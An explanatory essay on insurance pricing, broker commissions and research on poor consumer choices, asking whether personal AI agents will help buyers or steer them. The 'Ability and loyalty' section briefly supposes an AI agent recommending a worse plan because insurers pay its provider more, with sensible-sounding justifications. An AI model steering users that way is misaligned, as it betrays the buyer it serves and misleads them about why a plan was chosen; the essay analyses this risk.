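# Will personal AI agents improve consumer insurance choices or repeat broker steering?

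## How is consumer insurance chosen, sold and paid for?

Insurance is a contract in which a customer pays an insurer a regular sum, called the premium, and the insurer agrees to cover certain losses, such as those from a hospital stay, car crash, house fire or death. Households usually buy it differently from other things because they don't know how much of it they will use, the contracts are long, and the person who explains them often earns a commission, a payment from the insurer for selling the policy.

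Consumers can now shop for insurance with personal AI agents, software built on a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that researches, compares or buys on a user's behalf. Some can already fetch quotes, and a few can start a purchase. They could spare people expensive mistakes, but many of the companies that build or operate them also take money from insurers, which creates the same conflict of interest that human sellers have long had.

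### What a plan costs over a year

Health insurance has the most complicated prices, so it is the best example. In addition to the premium, the customer pays for care each year up to a set amount, the deductible, before the insurer starts paying. After that, the customer pays either a percentage of each bill (coinsurance) or a flat sum per visit (a copayment). Once the customer's payments for covered care in a year, not counting premiums, reach the out-of-pocket maximum, the insurer pays for all covered care for the rest of the year.

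In an example from *Your total costs for health care*, a guide on the US government's marketplace site HealthCare.gov, Jane has a plan with a $1,500 deductible, 20% coinsurance and a $5,000 out-of-pocket maximum. An office visit costs $125. In February, before she has reached the deductible, she pays all of it. In May, after she has reached the deductible, she pays $25. By October she has reached the maximum and pays nothing. Jane's maximum is fairly low compared with the 2026 ceiling, which is $10,600 for one person and $21,200 for a family, according to the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner.

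A plan's total yearly cost is twelve monthly premiums plus out-of-pocket spending. Out-of-pocket spending depends on the year's bill for covered care (x), the deductible (D), the coinsurance rate (c) and the out-of-pocket maximum (M). If x is no more than D, out-of-pocket spending is x. If x is larger, it is D + c(x − D) or M, whichever is smaller.

In this invented example, a household of one adult is choosing between two plans. The low-premium plan costs $300 a month, with a $5,000 deductible and an $8,000 out-of-pocket maximum. The high-premium plan costs $450 a month, with a $1,000 deductible and a $4,000 maximum. Both have 20% coinsurance.

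| Kind of year | Bill for care | Chance | Low-premium plan, total cost | High-premium plan, total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | $1,000 | 60% | $4,600 | $6,400 |
| Middling | $6,000 | 30% | $8,800 | $7,400 |
| Bad | $30,000 | 10% | $11,600 | $9,400 |
| Average, weighted by chance | $5,400 | | $6,560 | $7,000 |

In the middling year, for example, the low-premium customer pays $3,600 in premiums, the $5,000 deductible and $200 (20% of the remaining $1,000), for a total of $8,800.

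The low-premium plan is $440 cheaper on average but $2,200 more expensive in the bad year. Someone with little savings might sensibly give up the $440 to avoid that risk, so the plan that is cheapest on average may not be the best one for a given buyer.

The correct method is to calculate the cost in each kind of year and then average the results, because out-of-pocket spending does not rise in a straight line with the bill. Applying the formula once to the average bill of $5,400 gives $8,680 for the low-premium plan and $7,280 for the other, which reverses the correct ranking. In HealthCare.gov's tool, shoppers pick low, medium or high expected use and then see each plan's estimated total for that level. This is easier to follow, but shoppers have to weigh good and bad years themselves.

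All of this applies only to care the plan covers. Most US health plans have a provider network (the doctors and hospitals that have agreed terms with the insurer) and a drug list (the medicines the plan helps pay for). A customer whose cardiologist is outside the network may owe far more than the formula gives, and those bills may not count towards the maximum. A good choice therefore depends on facts about the buyer, such as their doctors and medicines, that are not in a price table.

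For car and home policies, the deductible usually applies to each claim rather than to the year. The policy limit caps what the insurer pays, and the customer bears any loss above it. A low premium can simply mean less cover.

### Who sells insurance

A captive agent sells for one insurer. An independent agent has contracts with several and can compare them. Some insurers also sell directly, through their own websites and staff. In 2024, independent agencies had 39% of the US market for home, car and other personal policies, captive agencies had 35% and direct sellers had 25%. These shares come from the agents' trade association and appear in the *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual filing of Goosehead Insurance, a large independent agency. Britons use intermediaries even more for life and illness cover. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found in *Structure of the UK pure protection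 market for retail customers* (2025) that intermediaries handled about 88% of new individual business in 2023.

A seller's panel is the set of insurers whose policies it can offer. In the UK, some advisers deal with a single insurer, some with a panel of several, and some with the "whole of the market", though the FCA notes that even whole-of-market advisers may leave out insurers that have not asked to be included. A customer can therefore get careful, honest advice and still miss the best policy because its insurer is not on the panel.

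Online sellers have kept this structure. An online broker such as eHealth shows plans on a website and enrols the customer there or by phone. Comparison sites vary. For Consumer Reports' *Beware of Auto Insurance Quote Comparison Sites Sharing Your Private Data*, the reporter Kaveh Waddell tried more than a dozen US sites for car insurance. Some, including Insurify and The Zebra, worked like an independent agent and returned quotes. Others, called lead generators, usually returned no quotes and passed the shopper's details to agents and marketers. Waddell often could not tell which kind of site he was using until he had entered all his information. No site he found had quotes from every major insurer, and two of the largest, State Farm and Farmers, do not let independent agents sell their policies.

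The important legal distinction is between people who act for the insurer and people who act for the customer. California's statute, reproduced in the California Department of Insurance's *Law Defining "Agents" and "Brokers"*, defines an insurance agent as someone who transacts insurance on behalf of an insurer. A broker is paid to transact insurance on behalf of another person, "with, but not on behalf of," the insurer. The state presumes that a seller is a broker if they hold a broker's licence and a bond and sign an agreement with the customer that discloses the services, the fees and any possible pay from the insurer. That presumption does not apply if the insurer has appointed the seller as its agent for that kind of policy.

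The distinction between insurance agents and brokers is not always clear in practice. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state regulators, tells consumers in *How to Choose an Insurance Agent* that agents represent insurers and earn commission, while brokers represent the buyer and generally charge a fee. But the California Department of Insurance warns that a California broker may collect commission from the insurer on top of the customer's fee. Many states also require insurers to appoint a broker as their agent before the broker can place business with them, so one person serves both sides. In *The Conflict and Burden of Insurer Appointments for Brokers*, Weston, Wells and Schwarzbach (2022) call for abolishing that requirement for this reason. The later text of California's definition of a broker, in Public.Law's *Insurance Code section 1623*, also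 leaves out life, disability and health insurance.

Because job titles are a poor guide, "broker" from here on means any person or firm that advises on and sells insurance for pay, whichever side they legally represent.

### How brokers earn their money

Insurers normally pay a broker a commission on each sale and another each time the customer renews. The relative size of the two varies a lot. Goosehead Insurance reports that its commissions in 2025 averaged 14% of the premium on new business and 12% on renewals. On a $2,000 home policy, that is $280 in the first year and $240 in each later year, so the broker earns more by keeping the customer, and slightly more again if the premium rises.

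Life insurers pay agents and brokers more commission in a policy's first year than in later years. In an example from NerdWallet's *Life Insurance Agents and Commissions*, an agent on a 70% commission earns $3,500 in the first year from a policy with a $5,000 annual premium, then perhaps $250 or less a year. To discourage sales of policies that customers soon stop paying for, insurers may reclaim some of the commission when this happens. In the UK, this clawback period usually lasts two or four years. Once it ends, a broker has a new financial incentive to suggest switching policies. The FCA observes that such switching can serve customers poorly because they are older by then and likely to be a higher risk.

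Medicare, the US public health programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, shows a third pattern. Its members can replace the government's own cover with a private plan (Medicare Advantage) or add a private drug plan (Part D), and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) caps what insurers may pay brokers for either. A CMS memo, *Contract Year 2027 Agent and Broker Compensation Rates, Referral/Finder's Fees, Submissions* (Mulcahy, 2026), gives the caps for 2027. In most states an insurer may pay up to $725 for a first-year Medicare Advantage enrolment and $363 for each renewal. The caps for a drug plan are $130 and $65. According to CMS's *Agent Broker Compensation*, the first-year rate applies again if the customer moves to a different type of plan, but a move between similar plans earns only the renewal rate. This removes much of the reward for pointless switching, but a broker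 can still earn more than five times as much for selling a Medicare Advantage plan as for selling a drug plan.

Some insurers pay brokers volume bonuses, called contingent commissions, on top of ordinary commission. These bonuses depend on how much business a broker places with the insurer and how profitable that business turns out to be. They are harder to see than ordinary commissions because they are based on a year's sales rather than any one policy. A Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner rule requires brokers to disclose the arrangement whenever a sale might contribute to a bonus, and provides sample wording in plain English.

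Referral fees go to firms that find customers, whether or not they also sell the insurance. EverQuote earns its revenue mainly by selling consumer referrals to insurers and agents. UK lead generators tend to charge either for each lead or for each completed sale. Charging per sale is much like commission, because the referrer is paid only if the customer buys. Medicare's 2027 cap on referral fees is $100 for a Medicare Advantage plan and $25 for a drug plan.

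Insurers also pay for visibility. eHealth's accounts on edgar.tools, a site that republishes company filings, list $498.0 million of commission in 2025 out of $554.0 million in revenue, plus $30.7 million from sponsorship and advertising. UK comparison sites get most of their income from commission paid by the companies they list, according to a blog post by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA (2017) was fairly relaxed about this, arguing that sites which compete for customers can push insurers to offer better deals. Its example was car insurance, which most people in the UK were by then buying with the help of such sites. So comparison funded by insurers can still leave customers better off than no comparison.

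### What a personal AI agent does

*Personal AI Agents* (Paul, Chorev and colleagues, 2026), a paper from IBM's consulting business, divides the agent's work into research, recommendation and transaction.

The agent first finds out who is in the household, which doctors they want to keep, what medicines they take and how large a surprise bill they could handle. It then searches for policies, but can find only those whose terms and prices it can access through public websites, a data connection to an insurer or a partner's panel. To rank them, it must do the arithmetic in the table above and judge how much a bad year would matter to this buyer. Next it explains its choice and answers questions, which a static comparison page cannot do, and this conversation gives the agent more opportunity to persuade the buyer.

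Applying means filling in forms, sometimes with answers about health or driving that must be accurate for a later claim to succeed. In the US, a company without a licence to sell insurance generally cannot give quotes and has to hand the shopper to someone who can. At renewal, the AI agent can easily repeat the whole search, which a person would find tedious.

Paul and colleagues define a personal AI agent as one that acts "without the insurer's control or sponsorship". This excludes agents that insurers control or sponsor, yet their list of consumer risks includes agents that favour insurers in commercial partnerships with the AI platform. Such an agent would still look like a personal AI agent to its user, so the term here covers both kinds, whoever pays the provider.

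### Ability and loyalty

An agent may recommend a poor plan because it lacks the ability to find a good one. It may also be able to find a good plan but recommend one that is worse for the customer because it pays the agent's provider more. This kind of disloyalty by an adviser is usually called steering.

If insurers paid the provider 5% of the premium, the provider would earn $180 a year from the low-premium plan in the invented example and $270 from the high-premium plan. If the agent then recommended the high-premium plan, it may have fallen into the averaging trap, it may have given sound advice because the household has no savings, or the extra $90 may have influenced the recommendation. The customer would see the same recommendation in all three cases, very likely with the same sensible-sounding reasons.

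Better models should help with the averaging mistake, but there is no obvious reason they would help with the $90, and a more capable agent may be better at justifying whichever plan it puts first. An agent has no commercial tie if no payment, ownership link or contract makes one recommendation worth more to its provider than another. Such an agent can still be bad at arithmetic. If an agent picks good plans in a test where nobody pays it, that is therefore evidence only of its ability.

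Measuring ability requires knowing what every available plan would have cost the buyer, which is largely why so much of the research comes from US health insurance. Many Americans choose from a fixed menu of plans with published terms, offered through an employer, a government marketplace or Medicare. HealthCare.gov marks some plans as having "easy pricing", which means they share the same deductible, copayments and out-of-pocket maximum as others in their category with that label. Insurers and public programmes also keep records of the care people went on to use, so a researcher can work out what the same person would have paid under each plan and identify any plan that was worse than another no matter what care the person needed. For measuring loyalty, CMS publishes a file of what each Medicare plan pays independent brokers in each county.

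It is harder to measure how much a bad choice costs in car insurance, because insurers price each driver individually and there is no reliable price for the policies a driver turned down. Consumer Reports compared initial quotes from five comparison sites with the same insurers' own quotes for the same driver and cover, and most differed by $10 to $40 a month.

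## How badly do people choose insurance on their own?

Many people buy insurance that costs them more than another policy they could have had. Researchers can't easily tell how much of this is a mistake, because buyers may know things about their health, savings or doctors that researchers don't. The easiest mistake to identify is choosing a dominated plan, which leaves the buyer worse off than an available alternative no matter what care they need or losses they have that year.

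### Plans that lose in every year

Suppose an employer offers two plans with the same insurer, doctors, drug list, 20% coinsurance and $4,000 out-of-pocket maximum. One has a $500 deductible and costs $250 a month. The other has a $1,000 deductible and costs $200 a month. (These figures are invented.)

| Year's bill for care | Total cost, $500 deductible | Total cost, $1,000 deductible | Extra cost of the lower deductible |
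|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $3,300 | $2,700 | $600 |
| $3,000 | $4,000 | $3,800 | $200 |
| $40,000 | $7,000 | $6,400 | $600 |

The lower deductible adds $600 a year to the premium. It can save the customer at most $400, because the insurer covers an extra $500 of bills but the customer still owes 20% coinsurance on that amount. In a year with very high bills it saves nothing, since the customer would reach the same $4,000 out-of-pocket maximum under either plan. The plan with the $500 deductible therefore always costs the customer at least $200 a year more.

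More generally, if two plans differ only in premium and deductible, the one with the lower deductible is dominated whenever its yearly premium exceeds the other's by more than (1 − c) times the difference in deductibles, where c is the coinsurance rate. Checking this doesn't require forecasting the buyer's health or knowing how they feel about risk.

In *Choose to Lose*, Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017) studied the insurance choices of 23,894 employees at a large US firm. Employees could build a plan from 48 combinations of deductible, coinsurance, copayment and out-of-pocket maximum. The plans were otherwise identical, and at the prices offered, a high-deductible plan beat nearly every equivalent plan with a lower deductible. Most employees chose a dominated plan, meaning one that would cost them more than an available alternative however much care they used. Their excess spending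 came to 24% of the premiums for the plans they chose. Low earners were more likely than high earners to choose dominated plans, and most employees did not switch to a better plan the next year.

People chose badly mainly because they did not understand health insurance well enough to compare the plans. The large menu of 48 options was not the main cause, since people made similar choices when the researchers ran experiments with hypothetical plans and much simpler menus. An informed dislike of high deductibles did not explain most of the bad choices either.

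Menus like this firm's are common. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, studied firms that offered both a high-deductible and a low-deductible plan. They estimate that at roughly half of these firms, the high-deductible plan was financially better across a wide range of possible health needs, typically by more than $500 a year. At 65% of firms, it also had the lower maximum possible spending for the year, so it often carried less financial risk despite its higher deductible.

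They attribute this to employers passing on to their staff the difference in average cost between the plans. Employees who expect large bills tend to prefer the low deductible, which raises that plan's average cost, a pattern economists call adverse selection. The difference in premiums then reflects who is in each plan as well as what each plan covers, and it can easily exceed the difference in deductibles.

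A shortage of cash can be a good reason to buy a dominated plan. Ericson and Sydnor point out in *Liquidity Constraints and the Value of Insurance* (2018) that the standard theory treats insurance as a lottery over the buyer's final wealth, which ignores when the bills arrive. A worker with $300 in the bank might manage an extra $50 a month in premiums but not a $1,000 hospital bill in January. The plan with the lower deductible would still cost her more over the year, but it might let her get treatment without borrowing. However, the experiments in *Choose to Lose* suggest that most buyers of dominated plans do not choose them for this reason.

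### Choosing a Medicare drug plan

In most markets, plans differ in more than price and few are strictly dominated, so researchers have to estimate what each plan would have cost each person. *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly* (Abaluck and Gruber, 2011) is the best-known attempt. It covers Medicare's Part D drug plans in 2006, the program's first year. The typical person in the data could choose from more than 40 stand-alone drug plans.

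Researchers matched about half of the 1.53 million people in a set of pharmacy claims to a drug plan, and further exclusions left a sample of 477,393 people with an average age of almost 75. They calculated what each person's actual prescriptions for the year would have cost under every available plan, including the premium. Only 12.2% had chosen the cheapest plan, and on average people could have saved 30.9% of their total drug plan spending by switching to it. Premiums and out-of-pocket costs averaged $953 for the part of the year people were enrolled, so a saving of that size is a little under $300.

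People choosing a plan in early 2006 didn't know what they would be prescribed later that year, so Abaluck and Gruber repeated the analysis using each person's 2005 prescriptions. The choices looked even worse. Some insurers may have set low first-year premiums to attract customers, but the average saving only fell to 25% when they used 2007 premiums.

A cautious buyer might also pay extra for a plan whose costs vary less. To measure that variation, the researchers calculated how much costs would have differed under each plan among 200 people with similar drug use in 2005. Over 70% of enrollees could have found a cheaper plan with no more variation than their own, and the typical saving was 23.3%.

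In 2006, standard Part D cover paid nothing for drug spending between $2,250 and $5,100, a gap nicknamed the donut hole. Plans that filled the gap cost more and were worth it mainly to people with high drug spending. Yet at almost every level of spending, about 10% of people bought this extra cover, even among those who used so few drugs that they were very unlikely to reach the gap.

Abaluck and Gruber then built a statistical model of how people weigh a plan's features. In simplified form, the value of plan j to person i is:

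value = β₀ × premium + β₁ × expected out-of-pocket cost + β₂ × variance of that cost + λ × other financial features + δ × quality + a random term

A well-informed buyer should give premiums and expected out-of-pocket costs the same weight (β₀ = β₁), because a dollar spent on either is worth the same. Features such as the deductible should matter only through their effect on what the buyer pays, so λ should be zero. A buyer who dislikes risk should have a negative β₂.

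People's choices failed all three tests. Among plans from the same insurer in the same state, they gave a dollar of premium more than five times as much weight as a dollar of out-of-pocket cost. In the simplest version of the model, they gave it about twice as much, so the direction is more certain than the size. They also chose as if full donut hole cover was worth over $300 beyond whatever it saved them, when its average saving was about $99. They paid almost no attention to variance, but Abaluck and Gruber put less weight on this result because risk is hard to measure. Abaluck and Gruber estimate that welfare would have been 27% higher if everyone had chosen rationally.

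### Keeping last year's plan

A good plan can become a poor choice as premiums, drug lists and the buyer's health change. Keeping last year's plan when a better one is available is called inertia. *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (Handel, 2013) measures it at a large US firm that replaced its health plans and required all employees to choose again. In later years, prices changed substantially, but employees who did nothing kept their existing plan.

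Handel compared employees who joined the firm in the year premiums rose with those who had joined a year earlier. His LSE summary, *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), describes two groups of about 1,500 people each, almost identical demographically and facing the same prices. The newcomers were much less likely to choose the comprehensive plan, which had become more expensive. Many in the earlier group already had it by default and kept it. Differences in tastes or health probably don't explain such a large gap between two such similar groups.

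Using a model that also accounts for health risk and risk aversion, Handel estimates that inertia amounts to an average switching cost of $2,032 a year, which is roughly how much better another plan would have to be before the average employee would move. This doesn't mean that every employee could have saved $2,032 by switching. The model doesn't show whether people stayed because they forgot, disliked paperwork or assumed that nothing had changed.

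Inertia is also large among people who buy their own insurance. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance*, a study of California's marketplace, estimates its cost at 44% of the average premium. This estimate doesn't show whether everyone would gain if everyone switched, because widespread switching changes premiums.

### Too much cover for small losses, too little for large ones

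Home insurance customers also seem to pay too much for low deductibles. Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, examined 50,000 policies from a large US insurer. A typical customer with a $500 deductible paid about $100 a year to avoid a $1,000 deductible. Fewer than 5% of these customers made a claim in a year, so the extra $500 of cover was worth less than $25 a year on average.

The low-deductible policy is not dominated, because a customer who has a claim comes out $400 ahead. But over ten years, a customer pays $1,000 for cover worth less than $250. Sydnor found that a standard model of risk aversion could explain these choices only if homeowners were implausibly averse to risk. A homeowner who feared a $500 loss that much would also turn down many gambles that ordinary people accept.

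People may instead give too much weight to unlikely events. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2012) estimated a model with both ordinary risk aversion and distorted probabilities, and found that overweighting small probabilities was an important factor in people's choice of deductible. In Sydnor's example, a customer with no aversion to risk would need to treat the chance of a claim as 20% for paying the extra $100 to make sense. A customer who believes the chance is 20% can be corrected with a fact, but it is harder to call customers mistaken if they know it is under 5% and still want the lower deductible.

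In more recent data, deductibles are large relative to expected annual losses. Liberty Street Economics' *What Millions of Homeowner's Insurance Contracts Reveal About Risk Sharing* (2026) covers US policies from 2021, when the most common deductible was $1,000. The median deductible was 0.3% of the cost of rebuilding the home, or $1,200 for a house that would cost $400,000 to rebuild. The median expected loss was only 0.09% a year, or $360 for the same house. At the median, expected losses were only 28% of the premium. Homeowners may reasonably pay well above the expected loss to avoid a disaster they couldn't afford, so that gap is not itself evidence of bad choices.

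Choosing too low a coverage limit may be the more dangerous mistake. The median limit in the same data was 77% of the rebuilding cost, which would leave the owner of that $400,000 house $92,000 short after a total loss. Such losses are rare, and at the median even a one-in-a-hundred-year event would cause damage of only 1.4% of the rebuilding cost. But people need insurance most for these rare losses. Cookson, Gallagher and Mulder note in a 2025 draft of *Coverage Neglect in Homeowners Insurance* that three-quarters of American homeowners say they are confident their insurance would fully replace their house, while disaster survivors have reported for decades that theirs did not. An adviser who looked only for a lower premium could make underinsurance worse.

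### Who chooses worse

The Dutch health system makes it possible to compare choices across a whole population. Every adult must buy a standard package of cover with a compulsory deductible, and can add up to €500 of voluntary deductible in return for a lower premium. If the discount for adding the full €500 were €240, a person who needed little care would gain €240, and a person who needed a lot would lose €260. If we ignore years in which people use only part of the extra deductible, adding it would save money on average for anyone with less than a 48% chance of using all of it.

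In *The Social Determinants of Choice Quality* (2020), Handel, Kolstad and colleagues linked people's choices of health insurance deductible to administrative records on their health, education, income and work. They predicted each person's health costs and checked whether the deductible suited them. Choices were poor on average, and many people would have gained substantially from a deductible they passed up. People with more education, especially those with analytical degrees or jobs, chose much better. Co-workers, neighbours and relatives also influenced one another's choices, which widened the inequality because people who choose well tend to know others who do.

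Sensible caution could explain some of the difference by income, since a €500 bill is a bigger problem for a poorer household. It is a less convincing explanation for why people with analytical training do better. The Dutch results and those for low earners in *Choose to Lose* suggest that the people who can least afford mistakes make more of them, and so have the most to gain from good advice.

### How many of these are really mistakes?

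One objection to the bleak picture of how people choose Medicare drug plans is that the cheapest plan may not be the best one. A retiree might pay more for an insurer that answers the phone, or for a plan that works at a nearby pharmacy. Abaluck and Gruber controlled for quality ratings and insurer brand, but no dataset records everything people care about.

In a comment also titled *Choice inconsistencies among the elderly* (2016), Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers tested the choices without assuming a particular formula for how people value plans. They found that, assuming people had full information, 79% of enrolment decisions from 2006 to 2010 were consistent with basic consumer theory. A model without psychological biases also better predicted choices outside the data used to build it.

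In their published reply, Abaluck and Gruber (2016) argue that this kind of test will inevitably miss mistakes. A choice fails only if some other plan is at least as good on every feature that the test allows people to value. Someone who pays $400 extra for a trivially better service rating would pass, because a person who cared enormously about service might do the same. They also report that their own model fits the data better on more comprehensive measures. Their criticism of the test seems right, so the 79% of choices that passed is closer to an upper limit on good choices than an estimate of them, and about a fifth failed even this generous test.

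The other objection is that people learn. Ketcham, Lucarelli and colleagues (2012), in *Sinking, Swimming, or Learning to Swim in Medicare Part D*, followed the same enrollees from 2006 to 2007. Their overspending fell by an average of $298, and 81% of them improved. The improvement was largest among those who had overspent most and those who switched plans. Some of it may have been luck, since people with an unusually bad first year would tend to do better in the second even without learning anything. But Ketcham, Lucarelli and Powers (2015), in *Paying Attention or Paying Too Much in Medicare Part D*, found that half of enrollees had left their original plan by 2010 and that they tended to switch when it became expensive. Overspending was also still below its 2006 and 2007 levels.

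Abaluck and Gruber reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Evolving Choice Inconsistencies in Choice of Prescription Drug Insurance* (2016). They found that the savings people missed had grown over time. They then separated changes in the plans on offer from changes in how people chose among a fixed set of plans, and found that neither individuals nor successive groups of enrollees learned much. People may leave a plan that has become very expensive without getting any better at comparing the alternatives. That would reconcile some of these findings but not all of them, because the two groups of researchers disagree even about whether overspending rose or fell.

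Dominated plans are valuable evidence because choosing one is hard to justify. If two plans share an insurer, a network and a drug list, hidden differences in quality can't explain the choice between them. If one is also cheaper at every level of spending, neither private knowledge about health nor fear of risk can justify choosing the other, and the only remaining defence is the timing of payments. We can't infer from these choices how common mistakes are in other markets, where the options may be harder or easier to compare. But large numbers of people get even an easy comparison wrong, so it is hard to believe that most of the apparent mistakes in harder markets are actually good choices.

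### What advice could fix

Advisers can help most with poor understanding. Buyers don't need to learn how coinsurance interacts with a deductible if someone shows them what each plan would cost in a good year and a bad one. The same calculation should help people who give premiums too much weight. It is natural to focus on the premium because it is a definite number, while out-of-pocket costs are a guess about the future, but adding the two together removes much of that temptation.

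Search costs are the time and effort of finding and comparing plans. Checking a list of medicines against 40 drug plans is tedious by hand, but software with the right data can do it easily. Some people who don't compare plans may be behaving sensibly, since saving $60 isn't obviously worth a weekend. If software cuts the work to five minutes, not comparing plans becomes a mistake.

Inertia is harder to fix, because people who don't think about their insurance don't ask for advice. Help at the first purchase won't stop a plan from becoming a bad one three years later. An adviser would have to check the plan at each renewal without being asked, tell the customer only when the saving was worth the trouble of switching, and preferably handle the paperwork. A personal AI agent could do this if it had permission and up-to-date information.

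Advisers should respect real preferences, such as wanting to keep a particular doctor or avoid a large bill in January. The claims records that researchers use mostly omit these preferences, so an adviser has to ask about them, and others can't easily check whether they were the true reason for recommending an expensive plan.

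## Do brokers correct these mistakes or steer customers?

A competent broker can fix many of the mistakes people make when they choose insurance alone, but the plan that suits the customer may pay the broker less than another. Brokers clearly steer customers in some markets, but it is harder to tell how often they do and whether their customers still end up better off than they would have alone.

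### When a commission changes the advice

*Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) models a market in which customers rely on an adviser to pick a suitable product and sellers compete to influence that adviser. The adviser wants the commission but also loses something when a customer gets the wrong product.

Suppose a broker can recommend policy A, which pays a commission of a, or policy B, which pays b. The broker thinks there is a probability p that A suits this customer better. A bad match costs the broker L, which is the money value of lost future business, possible penalties and a guilty conscience. On average, the broker gets a − (1 − p)L from recommending A and b − pL from recommending B, and so recommends A whenever

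a − b > (1 − 2p)L

If the commissions are equal, the broker recommends A only when p is above ½. If A pays more, that threshold falls to ½ − (a − b)/(2L), and the broker steers every customer whose p lies between the new threshold and ½ toward A.

In the first section's invented example, the high-premium plan paid $90 more in commission than the low-premium plan. If L is $500, the broker recommends the high-premium plan whenever it has at least a 41% chance of being better. The commission affects only close cases, and the broker still recommends the low-premium plan to customers who clearly need it. If L is $100, the threshold falls to 5%, and the broker recommends the high-premium plan to almost everyone.

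L may often be small in insurance because customers seldom discover a bad match. Someone with a dominated health plan still sees the insurer pay their bills. If a complaint would cost the broker $2,000 but only one bad match in 20 leads to a complaint, complaints add just $100 to L. Brokers don't have to be cynical to steer customers, since p is their own estimate and it is easy to think well of the policy that pays them more.

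An insurer may tolerate some unsuitable sales even when they lose it money. *Misselling through Agents* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2008) models a salesperson who has to both find customers and advise them. Strong sales incentives make the salesperson look harder for customers but also reward bad advice, so the firm weighs the expected losses from unsuitable sales against the cost of motivating its staff.

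Raising L may not reduce the bias if insurers can respond. Honda, Inderst and Ottaviani (2022), in *When Liability is Not Enough*, find that when advisers face more liability, firms pay larger bonuses and the bias stays the same. In the simple inequality, doubling both L, from $500 to $1,000, and the commission gap, from $90 to $180, leaves the threshold at 41%.

Bonuses tied to sales targets also distort advice in a way flat commissions don't. If an insurer pays a $5,000 bonus for the hundredth sale of the year, a broker with 99 sales has a strong incentive to make one more, while a broker with 40 has little. Two identical customers could get different advice depending on how close the broker is to the target when they call.

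One reason customers don't pay advisers a fee, according to *How (not) to Pay for Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2009), is that naive customers don't realise the adviser has a conflict of interest, so sellers can exploit them most through hidden payments. But commissions can also arise when wary customers expect biased advice. Commissions may even do some good by making advisers respond to differences in sellers' costs. An insurer with lower costs can afford a bigger commission, so advisers send it more customers, which isn't always bad for those customers.

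### Scripted shoppers in India

Studies of life insurance in India provide some of the clearest evidence of what commission-paid sellers recommend. For *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) sent trained shoppers with scripted stories to insurance agents. The work took place in Chennai in 2010 and 2011, according to *Bad Advice*, the project's page at J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

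The main comparison was between term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, and whole life insurance, which combines a death benefit with savings. Suppose, using invented figures, that a whole life policy costs 20,000 rupees a year and a term policy with the same death benefit costs 3,000. A customer who buys the term policy can put the other 17,000 rupees in the bank each year. In the Indian market, combining term insurance with bank savings gave the family the same protection and left the customer with more savings than whole life did. But agents had an incentive to sell whole life. If both policies paid a commission of 30% of the first year's premium, the agent would earn 6,000 rupees from whole life and 900 from term.

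The researchers varied what the shoppers said. Some said they wanted to protect their families as cheaply as possible, and others said they wanted help with saving. Some said a friend or another insurance agent had told them that term insurance was good, and others said they had been told the same about whole life.

Agents usually recommended the dominated products. In a 2012 draft of the paper, 60% to 80% of visits ended with an unsuitable recommendation. Cafemutual's *Competition, commission disclosure improve quality of advice* (2013), a trade-press report on the study, says that only 9% of agents gave suitable advice. The figures may differ because some agents recommended a good product and a bad one together. Shoppers who asked about the suitable product did better, but most of them still got bad advice.

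Agents also tended to agree with what the shopper already believed, even when it was wrong. They may do this because contradicting a customer risks losing the sale. This differs from pushing the product that pays the highest commission, although the two often coincide. In the 2016 version of the paper, Anagol and colleagues add that agents seemed to aim for the largest premium rather than the cover the customer needed, as one would expect when commission is a percentage of the premium.

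Competition helped somewhat. When shoppers who were unsure what they needed mentioned advice from another seller, agents were more likely to recommend a suitable product. An agent who thinks a rival has already described the cheaper product has more to lose by hiding it. The researchers changed what agents believed about one customer, not the number of sellers in the city, so the result is better evidence for getting a second opinion, and telling the first adviser about it, than for licensing more agents.

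From 1 July 2010, the Indian regulator made agents disclose their commissions on equity-linked life policies, according to *Insurance Agents*, a newsletter entry on the study (Plausibly Exogenous, 2025). Agents responded by recommending other high-commission products that had no disclosure requirement, so customers had little chance to use the new information. A rule covering every product would have prevented this switch, so the experiment doesn't show that disclosure always fails.

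The rate of bad advice in Chennai may not apply to other countries, where sellers have different training and face different penalties. The study is valuable because scripts set the shoppers' needs in advance, whereas real customers who buy an expensive policy may have had good reasons for wanting it.

### Medicare Advantage or Medigap

US brokers who sell Medicare plans face much closer supervision. CMS requires them to hold a state licence and score at least 85% on a test every year. Those who break the sales rules can lose their licence or their contracts with insurers. These requirements and penalties raise L. CMS also caps a − b for some choices by applying the same maximum commission to every Medicare Advantage insurer in a state.

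The cap doesn't equalise brokers' pay between Medicare Advantage and the main alternative. People who keep the government's own Medicare cover often add a drug plan and a Medigap policy, which is private insurance for Medicare's deductibles and coinsurance. Either option can be the right choice. Medigap usually costs more in premiums but lets people see any doctor who takes Medicare. Medicare Advantage plans often have low premiums and extra benefits, but most limit members to a network.

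CMS does not cap broker commissions for Medigap, so the comparison depends on what the Medigap insurer pays. The table uses a hypothetical Medigap policy that costs $150 a month and pays the same percentage commission every year. It adds that commission to the 2027 drug plan caps ($130 in the first year, then $65 a year) and compares the total with the Medicare Advantage caps for most states.

| What the customer buys | Broker's pay, first year | Each renewal | Total over five years |
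|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | $725 | $363 | $2,177 |
| Drug plan and Medigap paying 20% | $490 | $425 | $2,190 |
| Drug plan and Medigap paying 10% | $310 | $245 | $1,290 |

At 20%, a broker earns $235 more from Medicare Advantage in the first year, but about the same either way over five years. With an L of $500, that difference lowers the threshold for recommending Medicare Advantage from 50% to about 27% for a broker who needs money this year. At 10%, Medicare Advantage pays more over both periods. So brokers usually get their money sooner from Medicare Advantage, but they don't always earn more from it.

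The Medicare Advantage cap also varies by place. Mulcahy's CMS memo sets the first-year maximum at $902 in California and New Jersey, $816 in Connecticut, Pennsylvania and the District of Columbia, and $495 in Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. The drug plan cap is the same everywhere, so the difference between the two caps is largest in California and New Jersey.

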